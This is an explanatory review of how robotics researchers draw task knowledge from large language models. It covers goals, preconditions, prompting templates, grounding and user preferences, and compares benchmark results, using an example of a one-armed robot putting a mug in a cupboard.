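# Large language models as a source of task knowledge for robots, and how to check what they supply

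## What a robot must know to do a task, and what a language model can supply

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, to predict what is likely to come next in a passage. The trained model can answer questions, write recipes and list the steps of a household chore. In the early 2020s, robotics researchers began to use such models as a source of task knowledge, meaning knowledge of what a chore should achieve and how to carry it out. They use the term elicitation for getting this knowledge from a model by querying it and interpreting its answers. Because the answers draw on text about people in other rooms, they can mention a cupboard that the robot's kitchen lacks, or include steps that need two free hands, which the robot may not have. A sensible answer can also recommend a place for the cups that their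 owner does not want.

### A mug in a dish rack

*Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated one-armed mobile robot that had to tidy an office kitchen containing 35 objects. A mug in the dish rack belonged in the cupboard, with the door shut, but a mug on the table belonged in the dishwasher or the sink. The robot's sensors could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one, so it could distinguish the two cases only by where the mug was.

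To put the mug away, the robot needs a goal, which describes the world once the job is done, with the mug in the cupboard and the cupboard closed. It also needs a set of actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what it makes true or false). The conditions below follow the rules that an earlier version of the same system learned for loading a dishwasher. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) lists those rules in an appendix.

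| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open cupboard | Cupboard closed, hand empty | Cupboard open |
| Pick up mug | Hand empty, mug graspable | Mug in hand |
| Put mug in cupboard | Mug in hand, cupboard open | Mug in cupboard, hand empty |
| Close cupboard | Cupboard open, hand empty | Cupboard closed |

Only one order of these four steps reaches the goal without a detour. If the robot picks up the mug first, its hand is full and it can no longer open the cupboard. A person has a second hand for the door and would hardly notice the problem, so written advice on tidying seldom mentions it. The robot's embodiment (its body, sensors and skills) determines which steps are possible. An affordance is something a given robot can do with a given object, such as grasp it or open it. This robot can grasp the mug, for example, but not the dish rack.

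A robot's task model consists of the goal, the actions with their conditions and results, and the rules for choosing among the actions. If somebody has left the cupboard open, a robot that knows the goal can skip the first step, while a robot with only a memorised list has a step that no longer applies. For some tasks, the goal is hard to define. Laird, Mohan and colleagues give the example of a four-layer key lime cake in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*. Few people could define the finished cake precisely enough to work out how to make one, so they follow the recipe and assume that the right procedure yields the right cake. Putting away a mug is easier because its goal can be stated in one sentence.

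A robot can act on this knowledge only if the words are grounded, meaning linked to something it can perceive or do. Ordinary speech makes grounding hard. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) observes that people pick out objects by category, colour, position, earlier mention or use ("the cabinet where we keep the plates"). It compares three people's written descriptions of the same video of a simulated household robot. The descriptions refer to one table as a "round table with tablecloth", "the table" and "the gray table". Verbs are ambiguous too. "Cook" may mean pressing a button on a microwave that already holds the food, whereas "cook an egg" leaves open whether the egg should be boiled, scrambled or poached.

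A robot also needs to know its owner's preferences. *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents* (Kirk, Wray and Laird, 2023) gives the example of a can of beans, which could reasonably go in a cupboard or a pantry. A particular household probably clearly prefers one of them, and general knowledge of kitchens does not include that preference.

### Teaching a robot by talking to it

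A programmer can write a robot's task model, or the robot can acquire it through interactive task learning, in which a person teaches it a new task through conversation, and sometimes through gestures or demonstrations, usually while both look at the same scene. Chai, Cakmak and Sidner (2019) emphasise in *Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction* that the teacher should not need any special expertise. "Task" has a fairly specific meaning in this field. Wray, Taatgen and colleagues, in *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, require a task to have a goal, several separable steps, a duration of minutes to hours, and a human who can explain how to do it. Recognising a face does not qualify, because it happens in one quick step that nobody can put into words.

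A well-developed example is Rosie, an agent (a program that controls a robot) begun in 2011. Laird and colleagues report that it starts with only a few primitive actions, such as picking up a block, some basic spatial relations, and the fact that objects have colours, sizes and shapes. When the teacher uses a word it doesn't know, such as "red", Rosie asks for examples. An unfamiliar verb, as in "store the box in the pantry", leads to a longer exchange about what storing involves. The agent in the kitchen experiments comes from the same line of work. A person names the task, and the agent asks for the goal, connects the reply to what its sensors detect, and looks for actions that reach the goal. After doing the task once, it can repeat it without asking, so its developers call this one-shot learning.

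Both agents run on Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a framework of memories and processes that stays the same for every task. Developers build an agent by adding knowledge to it. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains how it works. A working memory holds the current situation, including sensor readings and active goals. Separate long-term memories hold skills (as if-then rules), general facts, and records of past experience. The agent acts by repeating a cycle that starts when some rules propose operators, which are candidate physical or internal actions. Other rules compare the proposals, a fixed procedure selects one, and further rules carry it out.

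When the mug is in the rack and the hand is empty, rules might propose both "open cupboard" and "pick up mug". If no rule ranks one above the other, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a substate, a temporary workspace where the agent can simulate the options. The simulation shows that picking up the mug first would keep the agent from opening the door, so the agent chooses to open the cupboard first and saves the result as a new rule. This look-ahead is a form of planning, or search, in which the program tries sequences of known actions until it finds one that reaches the goal.

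Soar agents lack general knowledge of the world. Laird rates the architecture on a list of human-like capabilities and gives it a plain "no" for core and commonsense knowledge. He adds that Rosie does not get very far without a human closely guiding it. A search through the actions in the table will find how to get a mug into the cupboard, but the table doesn't specify that mugs belong there.

### How a language model produces an answer

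A language model holds some information about where mugs go, which it expresses as probabilities over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the text someone sends it, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Because the draw is partly random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

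A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. If $p_i$ is the model's original probability for token $i$, the chance of drawing that token becomes

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the most likely tokens, and as $T$ approaches 0, sampling picks the most likely one almost every time.

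In a 2022 experiment, Kirk and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 for the first step in getting a ceramic plate from the table into the dishwasher. "Open" had a probability of 0.549 and "Pick" 0.206, followed by "Check" (0.067), "Go" (0.065) and "If" (0.027). At $T=1$, an answer would therefore begin with "Open" about 55% of the time, and by the formula above, a temperature of 0.5 would raise that to about 85%. "Open" is the right start for a robot with a single gripper, but the prompt helped GPT-3 by including a worked example in which the robot opens a closet before picking anything up.

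The results for goals were worse. To get three different suggestions for the plate, the agent queried GPT-3 once at temperature 0 and then at higher temperatures, stopping after about ten tries if it kept getting duplicates. It ranked the answers by their mean log probability, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k$ over the $n$ tokens of an answer. The paper prints the scores as positive numbers below 1, but log probabilities cannot be positive, so the scores must be on the ordinary probability scale. The top answer was the plate in the cupboard with the cupboard closed (0.915), followed by the plate in the dishwasher with the dishwasher turned on (0.901) and the plate in a sink full of water (0.866).

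The person rejected all three. The plate might be dirty, so it shouldn't go in the cupboard. Nobody wanted to run the dishwasher for one plate, and the robot could not work a tap.

These scores measure how typical an answer is as a continuation of the prompt, not whether it is correct. They are probably also inflated, because every answer opens with the same stock phrase, copied from the examples in the prompt, and those easily predicted words raise the average whatever destination follows. GPT-3 is several generations old, and a current model might make better guesses, but it would still have to guess. The prompt gave only the task, which was to tidy the kitchen, and the fact that a plate was on the table. It didn't include whether the plate was dirty or what its owner wanted done with it.

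Kirk and colleagues compare language models with curated knowledge bases, which are databases of facts that people compile and check by hand. The models contain far more knowledge, but it comes largely from unvetted web text, so its origin is unknown and it very likely includes errors and contradictions. Neither source contains information about where the robot is, what it can sense or what it is trying to do, so the agent has to include that in the query. The agent also has to interpret the reply. For example, a human cook could follow the scrambled egg recipe that Lindes and Skiker got from ChatGPT in 2025, but a typical robot's language system could not handle its vocabulary and unstated assumptions.

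### Three sources of task knowledge compared

Before running their 2022 experiment, Kirk and colleagues rated human instruction, search and language models on six properties.

| Property | Human instruction | Search over known actions | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies goals | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Supplies control (which action when) | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Relevance to this situation | Strong | Strong | Uncertain |
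| Breadth | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Correctness | Strong | Strong | Uncertain |
| Affordability | Weak | Strong | Strong |

A human teacher is the best source on every measure except the effort required. The teacher can see the room and knows what the outcome should be, but has to be present and paying attention. Search takes few resources, and its results are correct as long as the robot's descriptions of its own actions are correct. It becomes impractical when there are many possible actions or the solution is long, and it cannot start without a goal. A language model has broad knowledge and can propose goals, which search cannot do, and GPT-3 queries for the whole experiment cost well under ten dollars. However, its answers may not be relevant or correct.

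Language models are attractive mainly because they could reduce the work of giving a robot task knowledge. Kirk and colleagues hope that a model can replace much of the extensive training, human instruction or hand-coding otherwise required. SayCan, a 2022 robot system that chains together low-level skills suggested by a language model, needed more than 68,000 remotely operated demonstrations, along with simulations that people had rated, to learn those skills. TacAir-Soar, a set of simulated military pilots, has more than 8,000 rules. Even when an agent can solve a problem unaided, a person normally has to turn the problem into a specification it can use. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) show in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* that a language model can do that step too.

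To measure how much teaching the model saved, we can start with the 35 conditions the robot had to satisfy in the 2022 kitchen, where it had 30 objects to move and five doors or drawers to leave shut.

| Sources used | Conditions satisfied | Instructions from the person | Words | Of which yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 100% | 76 | 757 | 0 |
| Instruction and search | 100% | 40 | 603 | 0 |
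| Search and language model | 54% | 14 | 76 | 0 |
| All three | 100% | 70 | 360 | 43 |

When nobody checked the model's suggestions, the kitchen ended up a little over half tidy. Having a person answer yes or no to them raised the result to 100%. The fair baseline for that last row is instruction with search, because search was available before language models. Compared with that baseline, the person spoke fewer words but had to respond 70 times instead of 40.

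Most of those responses, 43, were easy yes/no answers. The other 27 were instructions (the paper reports 37, apparently a subtraction error). Fourteen of the 27 were presumably the ones that name the task and its parts, as in the run without a teacher. That leaves 13 goals for the person to describe, compared with 26 when the agent had only search to help it, so the model supplied half the goals. The test used a single simulated kitchen with an experimenter as the teacher, so the proportion could easily differ elsewhere.

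The model was much better at steps than at goals, but unfortunately a robot that can find the steps by search needs little help with them. When the agent asked for actions, 96% of GPT-3's first suggestions were correct. When it asked only for goals, the person accepted just 30% of the suggestions, partly because of the method, in which one wrong idea about an object tended to be followed by two similar ones. For a glass in the dish rack, the agent first suggested putting it in the dishwasher and turning the machine on. It then suggested putting the glass in the cupboard and closing the door, which the person accepted.

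## Why prompting alone falls short

The easiest way to get better answers from a language model is prompt engineering, which changes only the text the model receives, through instructions, context or examples. The model and the program around it stay the same. A tidying robot needs information about dozens of objects, and writing each prompt by hand would be tedious. Its program can instead use template-based prompting, which fills a fixed pattern with the current task, place and object.

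### Filling in a template

The template that Kirk and colleagues used in their 2022 kitchen study has four slots: the task, the robot's location, the object, and the object's location. The worked examples above the slots come from a mailroom rather than a kitchen. The table shows one example next to the lines for a plastic bottle.

| Part | Worked example | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Task name | deliver package | tidy kitchen |
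| Context | In mailroom, aware of a package addressed to Gary | In kitchen, aware of a plastic bottle on the counter |
| Goal | Package is in Gary's office | *GPT-3's answer:* bottle is in the recycling bin |
| Steps | Pick up package; go to Gary's office; put package onto desk | *GPT-3's answer:* pick up bottle from counter; put bottle in recycling bin |

For the mug, the agent changes the end of the context line to "mug in dish rack". Plain-text markers separate the parts of the prompt. They have no special meaning for GPT-3, but it tends to copy them, so the agent can use them to split the reply into a goal and a list of steps. The examples also make GPT-3 more likely to use short sentences and familiar verbs, which matters because the agent's own language system is limited.

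To get a single action, the agent prompts in two stages. It first asks GPT-3 for one word and considers the five most likely candidates. It drops a verb it knows if the verb's probability is below 0.09, and an unfamiliar one if it is below 0.5. Of the five words GPT-3 offered for the ceramic plate, only "Open" and "Pick" pass. The agent then adds each remaining word to the prompt and has GPT-3 finish the sentence.

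### Four requirements on an answer

A fluent reply may still be useless to a robot. Kirk and colleagues set out four requirements for a reply in 2023, and the table gives an example that fails each one.

| Requirement | Failed answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable: the robot can parse it | "Microwave the chocolate milk" | The robot has no action called "microwave" |
| Groundable: its words match things in the surroundings | Close the recycling bin | The bin had no lid |
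| Matched to the body: this robot can do it | Pick up the plate from the dish rack | The cupboard was still shut, and the robot's only hand would be full |
| In line with the user's wishes | Put the food in the cupboard | The person wanted it in the pantry |

The milk example comes from *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022). The other three failures happened in the simulated kitchen. An answer is viable if the robot can interpret it, ground it and carry it out. It is situationally relevant if it also matches what this user wants. An answer that isn't viable usually causes a visible failure, such as an unknown word or a blocked action, but a viable answer that the user doesn't want causes no error, as when the robot puts a dirty mug away with the clean ones.

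### How much correction people had to give

The 2022 kitchen experiment shows roughly how often the template fell short. When the agent needed a goal, it offered the person up to three of GPT-3's suggestions and asked the person to describe the goal if they rejected them all. When it needed steps, it tried search first, then GPT-3, then the person. Kirk and colleagues tested six combinations of these sources, including two that limited or removed search but kept the language model and the person. Search depth is the number of actions the agent tries in a row. Putting the mug away takes four actions, so a search limited to two fails and the agent has to ask GPT-3 for a step.

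| Sources besides the person | Instructions | Words | Suggestions accepted | Suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 112 | 348 | 52 | 36 |
| Language model, search to depth 2 | 94 | 384 | 27 | 40 |
| Language model, search to depth 4 | 70 | 360 | 13 | 30 |

(The last two columns follow from the reported acceptance rates of 59%, 40% and 30%.)

Adding GPT-3 alone cut the word count by more than half compared with unaided teaching by a person, but raised the number of interruptions from 76 to 112. Adding search then removed many of the interruptions but hardly changed the word count, since a "yes" is only one word. The acceptance rate fell as search went deeper because search now supplied the steps, which GPT-3 mostly got right, and the remaining questions were all about goals.

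When the agent used GPT-3's top suggestion without asking anyone, Kirk and colleagues counted 16 failures. Three came from the bin without a lid, three from putting empty bottles and cans in the fridge, and two from choosing the cupboard over the pantry. The prompt didn't mention that the bin was open or the bottles empty, so GPT-3 couldn't account for either. Most of the data came from a simulation inside Soar in which the robot never misperceived or dropped anything, so a physical robot would probably have needed more correction.

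Kirk and colleagues tested the template again in 2024 on three tasks. Without a person, it completed 52.5% of the kitchen task, 66.7% of a grocery-storing task and 35.7% of an office-tidying task. When a person was asked about the suggested goals, they accepted only 33%, 62% and 18%, respectively. For 20 of the 35 kitchen objects, the template never produced an answer relevant to the situation. The group called the method impractical for a robot and built STARS, which checks answers before using them.

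### Plans that sound right and plans that run

Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with whole plans. Without training the language models further, they gave them one worked example and the name of a household task, such as "make breakfast", and asked for the steps. They tested 88 tasks in VirtualHome, which simulates seven homes and supports 42 basic actions.

A plan counted as executable if the simulator could parse it and every step met common-sense conditions, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Ten people judged correctness by answering yes or no to whether the steps would complete the task.

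| Source of the plan | Executable | Judged correct | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version tested | 39% | 29% | 4.2 |
| GPT-3, largest version | 8% | 78% | 9.7 |
| GPT-3, steps translated into allowed actions | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| People | 100% | 70% | 9.7 |

GPT-3's plans sounded better than the human-written ones, but almost none of them could be executed. People had written their plans in an interface that accepted only valid actions, which made the plans executable but limited what they could express. More of GPT-2's plans were executable, partly because it often ignored the task and repeated the example from the prompt, which was already executable.

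To make GPT-3's plans run, Huang and colleagues matched each step against a list of all 47,522 steps the simulator allows. For a phrase $\hat a$ written by GPT-3 and an allowed action $a$, the score is

$$\cos\big(f(\hat a), f(a)\big) + \beta\, P(\hat a)$$

$f$ turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and the cosine measures how close two lists are. $P(\hat a)$ is the mean log probability of the phrase, and $\beta$ sets its weight in the score. The program adds the highest-scoring action to the prompt before GPT-3 writes the next step, so later steps build on actions that exist.

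Executability rose from 8% to 73%, but correctness fell from 78% to 66%. Some phrases, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", combined several actions and had no good match. Other plans stopped too early, partly because the simulator lacked an action they needed. The drop in correctness is less certain than the gain in executability, because the correctness figures have standard errors of 6.4 and 8.4 points.

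The method also used prompt engineering alone to select the worked example most similar to the new task. Without this step, executability for GPT-3 was 61% instead of 73%. Matching to allowed actions, which a program did outside the prompt, helped more, as executability was 36% without it.

Huang and colleagues' system planned without observing the room, which may explain some of the conflict between making plans sound right and making them executable. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) took the simulated home into account when choosing each step. It reported 310% higher executability and 147% higher correctness than a leading earlier method, so it is possible to improve both at once.

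### Comparing prompting techniques

*A Comparison of Prompt Engineering Techniques for Task Planning and Execution* (Bode, Pätzold and colleagues, 2024) tested five of the prompting techniques then available on a simulated service robot in a four-room home. The robot had five functions: drive, find, grasp, place and exit. It could carry two objects, and the simulator explained most failed calls so that the model could try again.

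The four tasks were fetching an object, choosing what to fetch based on what was in another room, moving one fork for every orange in the kitchen, and spreading objects so each room had at least one. The researchers ran each combination 50 times with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20 times with GPT-4 Turbo.

With "adaptive functions", a program hides any function that cannot currently work, such as placing an object when the robot holds none. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out a plan before acting, while ReAct has it alternate between reasoning and acting. The remaining techniques add a worked example or a summary of what the robot holds and has found. Each cell below gives the success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then for GPT-4 Turbo.

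| Technique | Fetch | Conditional | Count and match | Distribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2% / 100% | 0% / 90% | 0% / 85% | 0% / 45% |
| Adaptive functions (AF) | 22% / 100% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 60% | 4% / 90% |
| AF, chain-of-thought | 46% / 100% | 2% / 70% | 0% / 70% | 0% / 20% |
| AF, example | 100% / 100% | 38% / 100% | 20% / 70% | 2% / 65% |
| AF, ReAct, example | 100% / 100% | 44% / 100% | 10% / 95% | 10% / 70% |
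| AF, ReAct, example, summary | 100% / 100% | 72% / 100% | 14% / 100% | 0% / 50% |

Adding one worked example to the prompt made GPT-3.5 Turbo reliable at fetching, but more elaborate prompts did not consistently help. With the most elaborate prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on three tasks but only 50% on distributing objects, where adaptive functions alone reached 90%. Waiting for the model on the counting task also took about 72 seconds with that prompt, compared with 24 with the plain one. Small differences between the GPT-4 Turbo scores mean little, since 10 points is two runs out of 20.

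The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-4 Turbo with the plain prompt succeeded 80% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo with its best prompt reached about 47%. *LEO-RobotAgent* (2025) later found the same benefit from examples on a drone that had to search for objects. Step-by-step reasoning also helped, though it took substantially longer, and combining it with examples worked best.

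In October 2026, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reported a stricter test. It described 50 planning tasks in ordinary English, including the requirements and effects of every action. Each task also had a hidden model in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard notation for actions, starting states and goals. A program called a validator checked every step of each plan against that model.

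One study compared six prompting strategies on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 2.0 models. On the 40 solvable tasks, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 77.5%, the best result in the study, but did not help the weakest Gemini model. A strategy that generates and scores several partial plans used about 22 times as many tokens as a plain prompt and lowered success for three of the four models. With so few tasks, the study could confirm only differences of at least 25 percentage points, and no strategy improved on the plain prompt by that much. Average success varied more across models (17% to 61%) than across strategies (28% to 48%).

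All four were older models without training in long reasoning. The researchers chose them because developers had designed the prompting strategies for such models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking and OpenAI's o1 each solved 63.4% of the planning problems, more than the models without such reasoning. Both are now old too, so the figure is weak evidence of the best success rate available today.

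### What a richer prompt can fix

Much of the older evidence comes from prompts that told the model almost nothing. Current models accept tool descriptions and much longer prompts, and vision-language models also accept images. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) prints a more detailed prompt for a simulated household robot, with slots for the available actions, worked examples, the person's request and the results of earlier actions. The prompt also states when each action is valid. For example, the robot may pick up an object only if the robot is close to it and holding nothing, and the object isn't inside a closed container. These are the same sort of preconditions as those in the mug's action table, written in English.

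Extra context can prevent many failures. In their 2024 kitchen experiment, Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty, that bottles and cans were empty, and that non-perishable food belonged in the pantry. Adding those three sentences to a system where STARS was already filtering out unusable answers raised task completion from 77.5% to 92.5% without human supervision.

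A longer prompt isn't always better. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara, 2026) compares a single long prompt covering every type of command with a chain of two shorter ones. The first classifies the command, and the second generates the actions using instructions for that type only. Over 100 household commands, the chain raised the success rate from 81% to 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For two small models running on a laptop, the rate rose from 7% to 33% and from 17% to 54%. These gains are upper limits, because the test supplied the correct command type instead of relying on the first prompt to classify it.

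Giving a model images and long instructions doesn't remove the need for other components either. In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on simulated household routines with about nine goals each. Alone, a small and a large model scored 0.74% and 6.1%. Inside a system with separate planning, memory and error-checking parts, they scored 25% and 51%. GPT-5 in the same system met 59% of the conditions for the objects involved and finished 16% of the full routines, while people met 93% of the conditions. The simulator handled the robot's detailed movements, so poor motor control doesn't explain the gap.

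A richer prompt helps with some requirements more than others, and it comes closest to solving interpretability. A developer can list the allowed functions and their inputs, and capable models nearly always reply in the right format. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, only 1.3% of plans for solvable tasks were malformed, even with older models. Lindes and Skiker suggest also using a language model to translate a person's free-form speech into simpler sentences or a formal notation that the agent understands. Small models remain a problem. With the long prompt, some of the plans that Sim and colleagues collected from them turned into ordinary prose halfway through.

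Grounding improves when the prompt includes a list of visible objects or a picture of the room, but either can be wrong or incomplete. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a book-sorting task in which a book near the gripper can look as if the robot is already holding it. A camera also can't show a mug behind a closed cupboard door. In Sim and colleagues' tests on a real robot, all ten plans were valid, but the robot completed only six tasks. In one failure, the vision system didn't detect a bottle under the room's lighting, which rewording the planning prompt would not have fixed.

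A model may not check the current state even when it can. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also let their models act one step at a time and check the state at any point. The instructions advised the models to check if unsure, but they checked before only 7.3% of their actions. No model solved more than 40% of the solvable tasks this way.

Models can make some use of a description of the robot's body in the prompt. *OmniEVA* (2025) puts the length of the robot's arm in the prompt, and a model trained to reason about such limits adapted its plans to arms of 75 and 70 centimetres. Following stated rules every time is harder. The English descriptions in the October 2026 tests gave the conditions for each action, yet under every prompting strategy between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks broke at least one condition. The mug task includes such a rule, since the hand must be empty before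 the cupboard can open. A stronger model would break such rules less often.

Some physical limits are also hard to express in words. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a plan can make sense and still fail because of the robot's joints or the shape of an object. In *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration*, Tankersley (2026) therefore has the language model choose only which object to move, where it should end up, how to approach it and what to avoid. Other programs calculate the grasp, the reach and the risk of collision.

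Preferences are different, because only the user may know the missing information. If someone has said that food goes in the pantry, the prompt can include it, which is partly what the three extra sentences did in Kirk and colleagues' kitchen. If nobody has said so, adding more about kitchens in general won't reveal where this user wants the food. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) draws on a dataset in which people marked acceptable places for household objects, and different people often accepted different places for the same object. A model with access to the user's past choices could make a better guess, but somebody would have to record those choices first.

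No prompt can guarantee a correct answer. An instruction such as "never pick up the mug before opening the cupboard" makes the wrong order less likely but doesn't rule it out. Models can also fail to detect that a task is impossible. In the October 2026 tests, the prompts explained how to report that no plan existed, but the models did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks.

A separate program can enforce a rule by blocking every action that breaks it, if the rule is right and the program's information about the situation is accurate. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) added such checks to a language-model planner and tested it on a real four-legged robot that had to pick up and place objects. The combination completed all of the tasks, compared with 50% for the language model alone and 30% for a conventional planner alone.

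## What language models get right and wrong about everyday physical tasks

When a robot that should put away a mug leaves it in the dish rack, an overall success rate includes the failure but not its cause. The language model may have chosen the wrong place for the mug, left out opening the cupboard, or named a cupboard that the kitchen doesn't have. Each error needs a different remedy, so it helps to test separately whether the model knows where things belong, which steps a task requires, and what is in the room.

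### Object properties and tools

Ocker, Deigmöller and Eggert (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models as a Source of Common-Sense Knowledge for Robots*, asked 20 people to complete 97 action patterns, each naming an action and an object, such as cutting bread. The participants filled in suitable tools, the object's state before and after the action, and the tool's position relative to the object. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the open model BLOOMZ and BERT (an older model that fills in missing words) for the same information. They gave the models a list of candidate answers to stand in for what a robot's camera would detect.

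They scored the answers by F1, which many later tests also use. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's answers that appear in the answer key. Recall $R$ is the share of the key's entries that the model gave. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For cutting bread, the answer key lists a knife, a fork and a key. A model that answers only "knife" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5, although a robot with a knife needs nothing else. The study therefore also computed F1 against only the first few entries of the answer key, and "knife" scores 1 against the first entry alone.

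The GPT models did best at naming tools, ahead of a method based on ConceptNet, a community-built database of common-sense facts. BERT did well on spatial relations, and all the models did worse on object states. The paper shows these scores only as curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. Ocker and colleagues also requested 100 action patterns about kitchens in general, and judged all 100 valid. This test is easier because any valid facts about kitchens count, whereas a robot needs the right fact about the object in front of it. The researchers concluded that language models could help fill a knowledge base but were not reliable enough to guide a robot alone.

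A robot also has to relate an object's properties to its own body. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 164 pictures, each paired with a rule about the robot. The pictures are part of ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) for physical safety. One rule limited the robot to 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the model had to point to the objects that met it. Pointing to any forbidden object counted as a violation.

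Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Rules about the gripper were among those they broke most often. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp and had to avoid any grip that would let the object swing round, as a mug could if held by its handle. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to grip.

Training a Gemini robotics model on 200 further examples gave it the lowest violation rate of all the models compared. But those examples came from the same process as the test, so the gain could be smaller on other pictures.

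### Usual places

The closest evidence on whether models know where things belong comes from the benchmark in *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They tested 18 models on four separate abilities: turning an instruction into a formal goal, splitting the goal into subgoals, putting actions in order, and writing the preconditions and effects of actions. The tasks came from two household simulators, VirtualHome (338 instructions), which Huang and colleagues also used, and BEHAVIOR (100 tasks).

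The benchmark later became a competition with a hidden test set. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition. Each cell in the table gives the percentage score for VirtualHome, then for BEHAVIOR. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best BEHAVIOR average in 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro was run on the 2025 test without extra training, while the winning team trained its models for the competition.

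| Ability | o1-preview, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Winning team, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals (F1) | 42.7 / 81.6 | 37.8 / 85.4 | 65.4 / 99.6 |
| Subgoals (tasks completed) | 89.4 / 60.0 | 71.3 / 59.0 | 78.7 / 97.0 |
| Order of actions (tasks completed) | 65.2 / 81.0 | 67.6 / 72.0 | 82.6 / 98.0 |
| Preconditions and effects (F1) | 48.0 / 69.5 | 45.1 / 58.1 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Preconditions and effects (planner finds a plan) | 72.4 / 89.0 | 91.0 / 96.0 | 99.8 / 99.0 |

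The 2024 and 2025 test sets differ, so the first two columns don't show whether models improved.

On goals that specify a relation between objects, such as a plate being in a dishwasher, o1-preview had an F1 of 82.8% in BEHAVIOR but only 52.2% in VirtualHome. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *HEAL* that BEHAVIOR's instructions tend to spell out the result, such as putting a modem under a table, so the model only has to translate them. VirtualHome's instructions leave more for the model to fill in. The higher score in BEHAVIOR therefore probably has little to do with knowing where things belong.

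Everyday phrasing can also mislead a model about where an object should go. For the task "serve a meal", every model that Li and colleagues tested put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" and leave out the plate because it is obvious.

Scores on these goals also depend heavily on how the answer key expresses them. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 274 VirtualHome items and tested it on 68 items from other types of task. Its F1 rose from 17% to 61% for relations and from 26% to 72% for goals overall. With so few training items, the model probably learned the key's conventions more than it learned about homes. For example, the key for washing dishes requires the plate, the cup and the dish soap to be "on" the dishwasher rather than in it.

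A low score can therefore result from unfamiliar notation rather than missing information about kitchens. But the tuned model still did worse on relations between objects than on the states of single objects, where it reached 88%. These results also don't measure what a particular owner wants.

### Order of steps

Models often leave out a step but seldom put steps in the wrong order. In BEHAVIOR, 36% of GPT-4o's plans lacked a necessary step, while 9% had steps in the wrong order and 1% tried something impossible with an object. For o1-preview, the figures were 6%, 0% and 2%. A typical omission is failing to open a closed container before taking something out of it.

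A general rule in the prompt can prevent many such omissions. The competition's second-placed team collected its models' errors and had GPT-5 turn them into rules, such as always opening a closed object before interacting with it. It put the rules in the prompt, queried Qwen, Gemini and GPT models, and had another model choose the best answer. Without any training, the system completed 81.9% of the VirtualHome tasks and 85.0% of the BEHAVIOR tasks. The design doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of choosing among several answers.

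These results are weaker evidence about a robot with one hand. The simulated person in VirtualHome can hold a computer mouse in one hand and a keyboard in the other, so a plan that picks up a mug before opening a cupboard might work there but fail on a one-handed robot.

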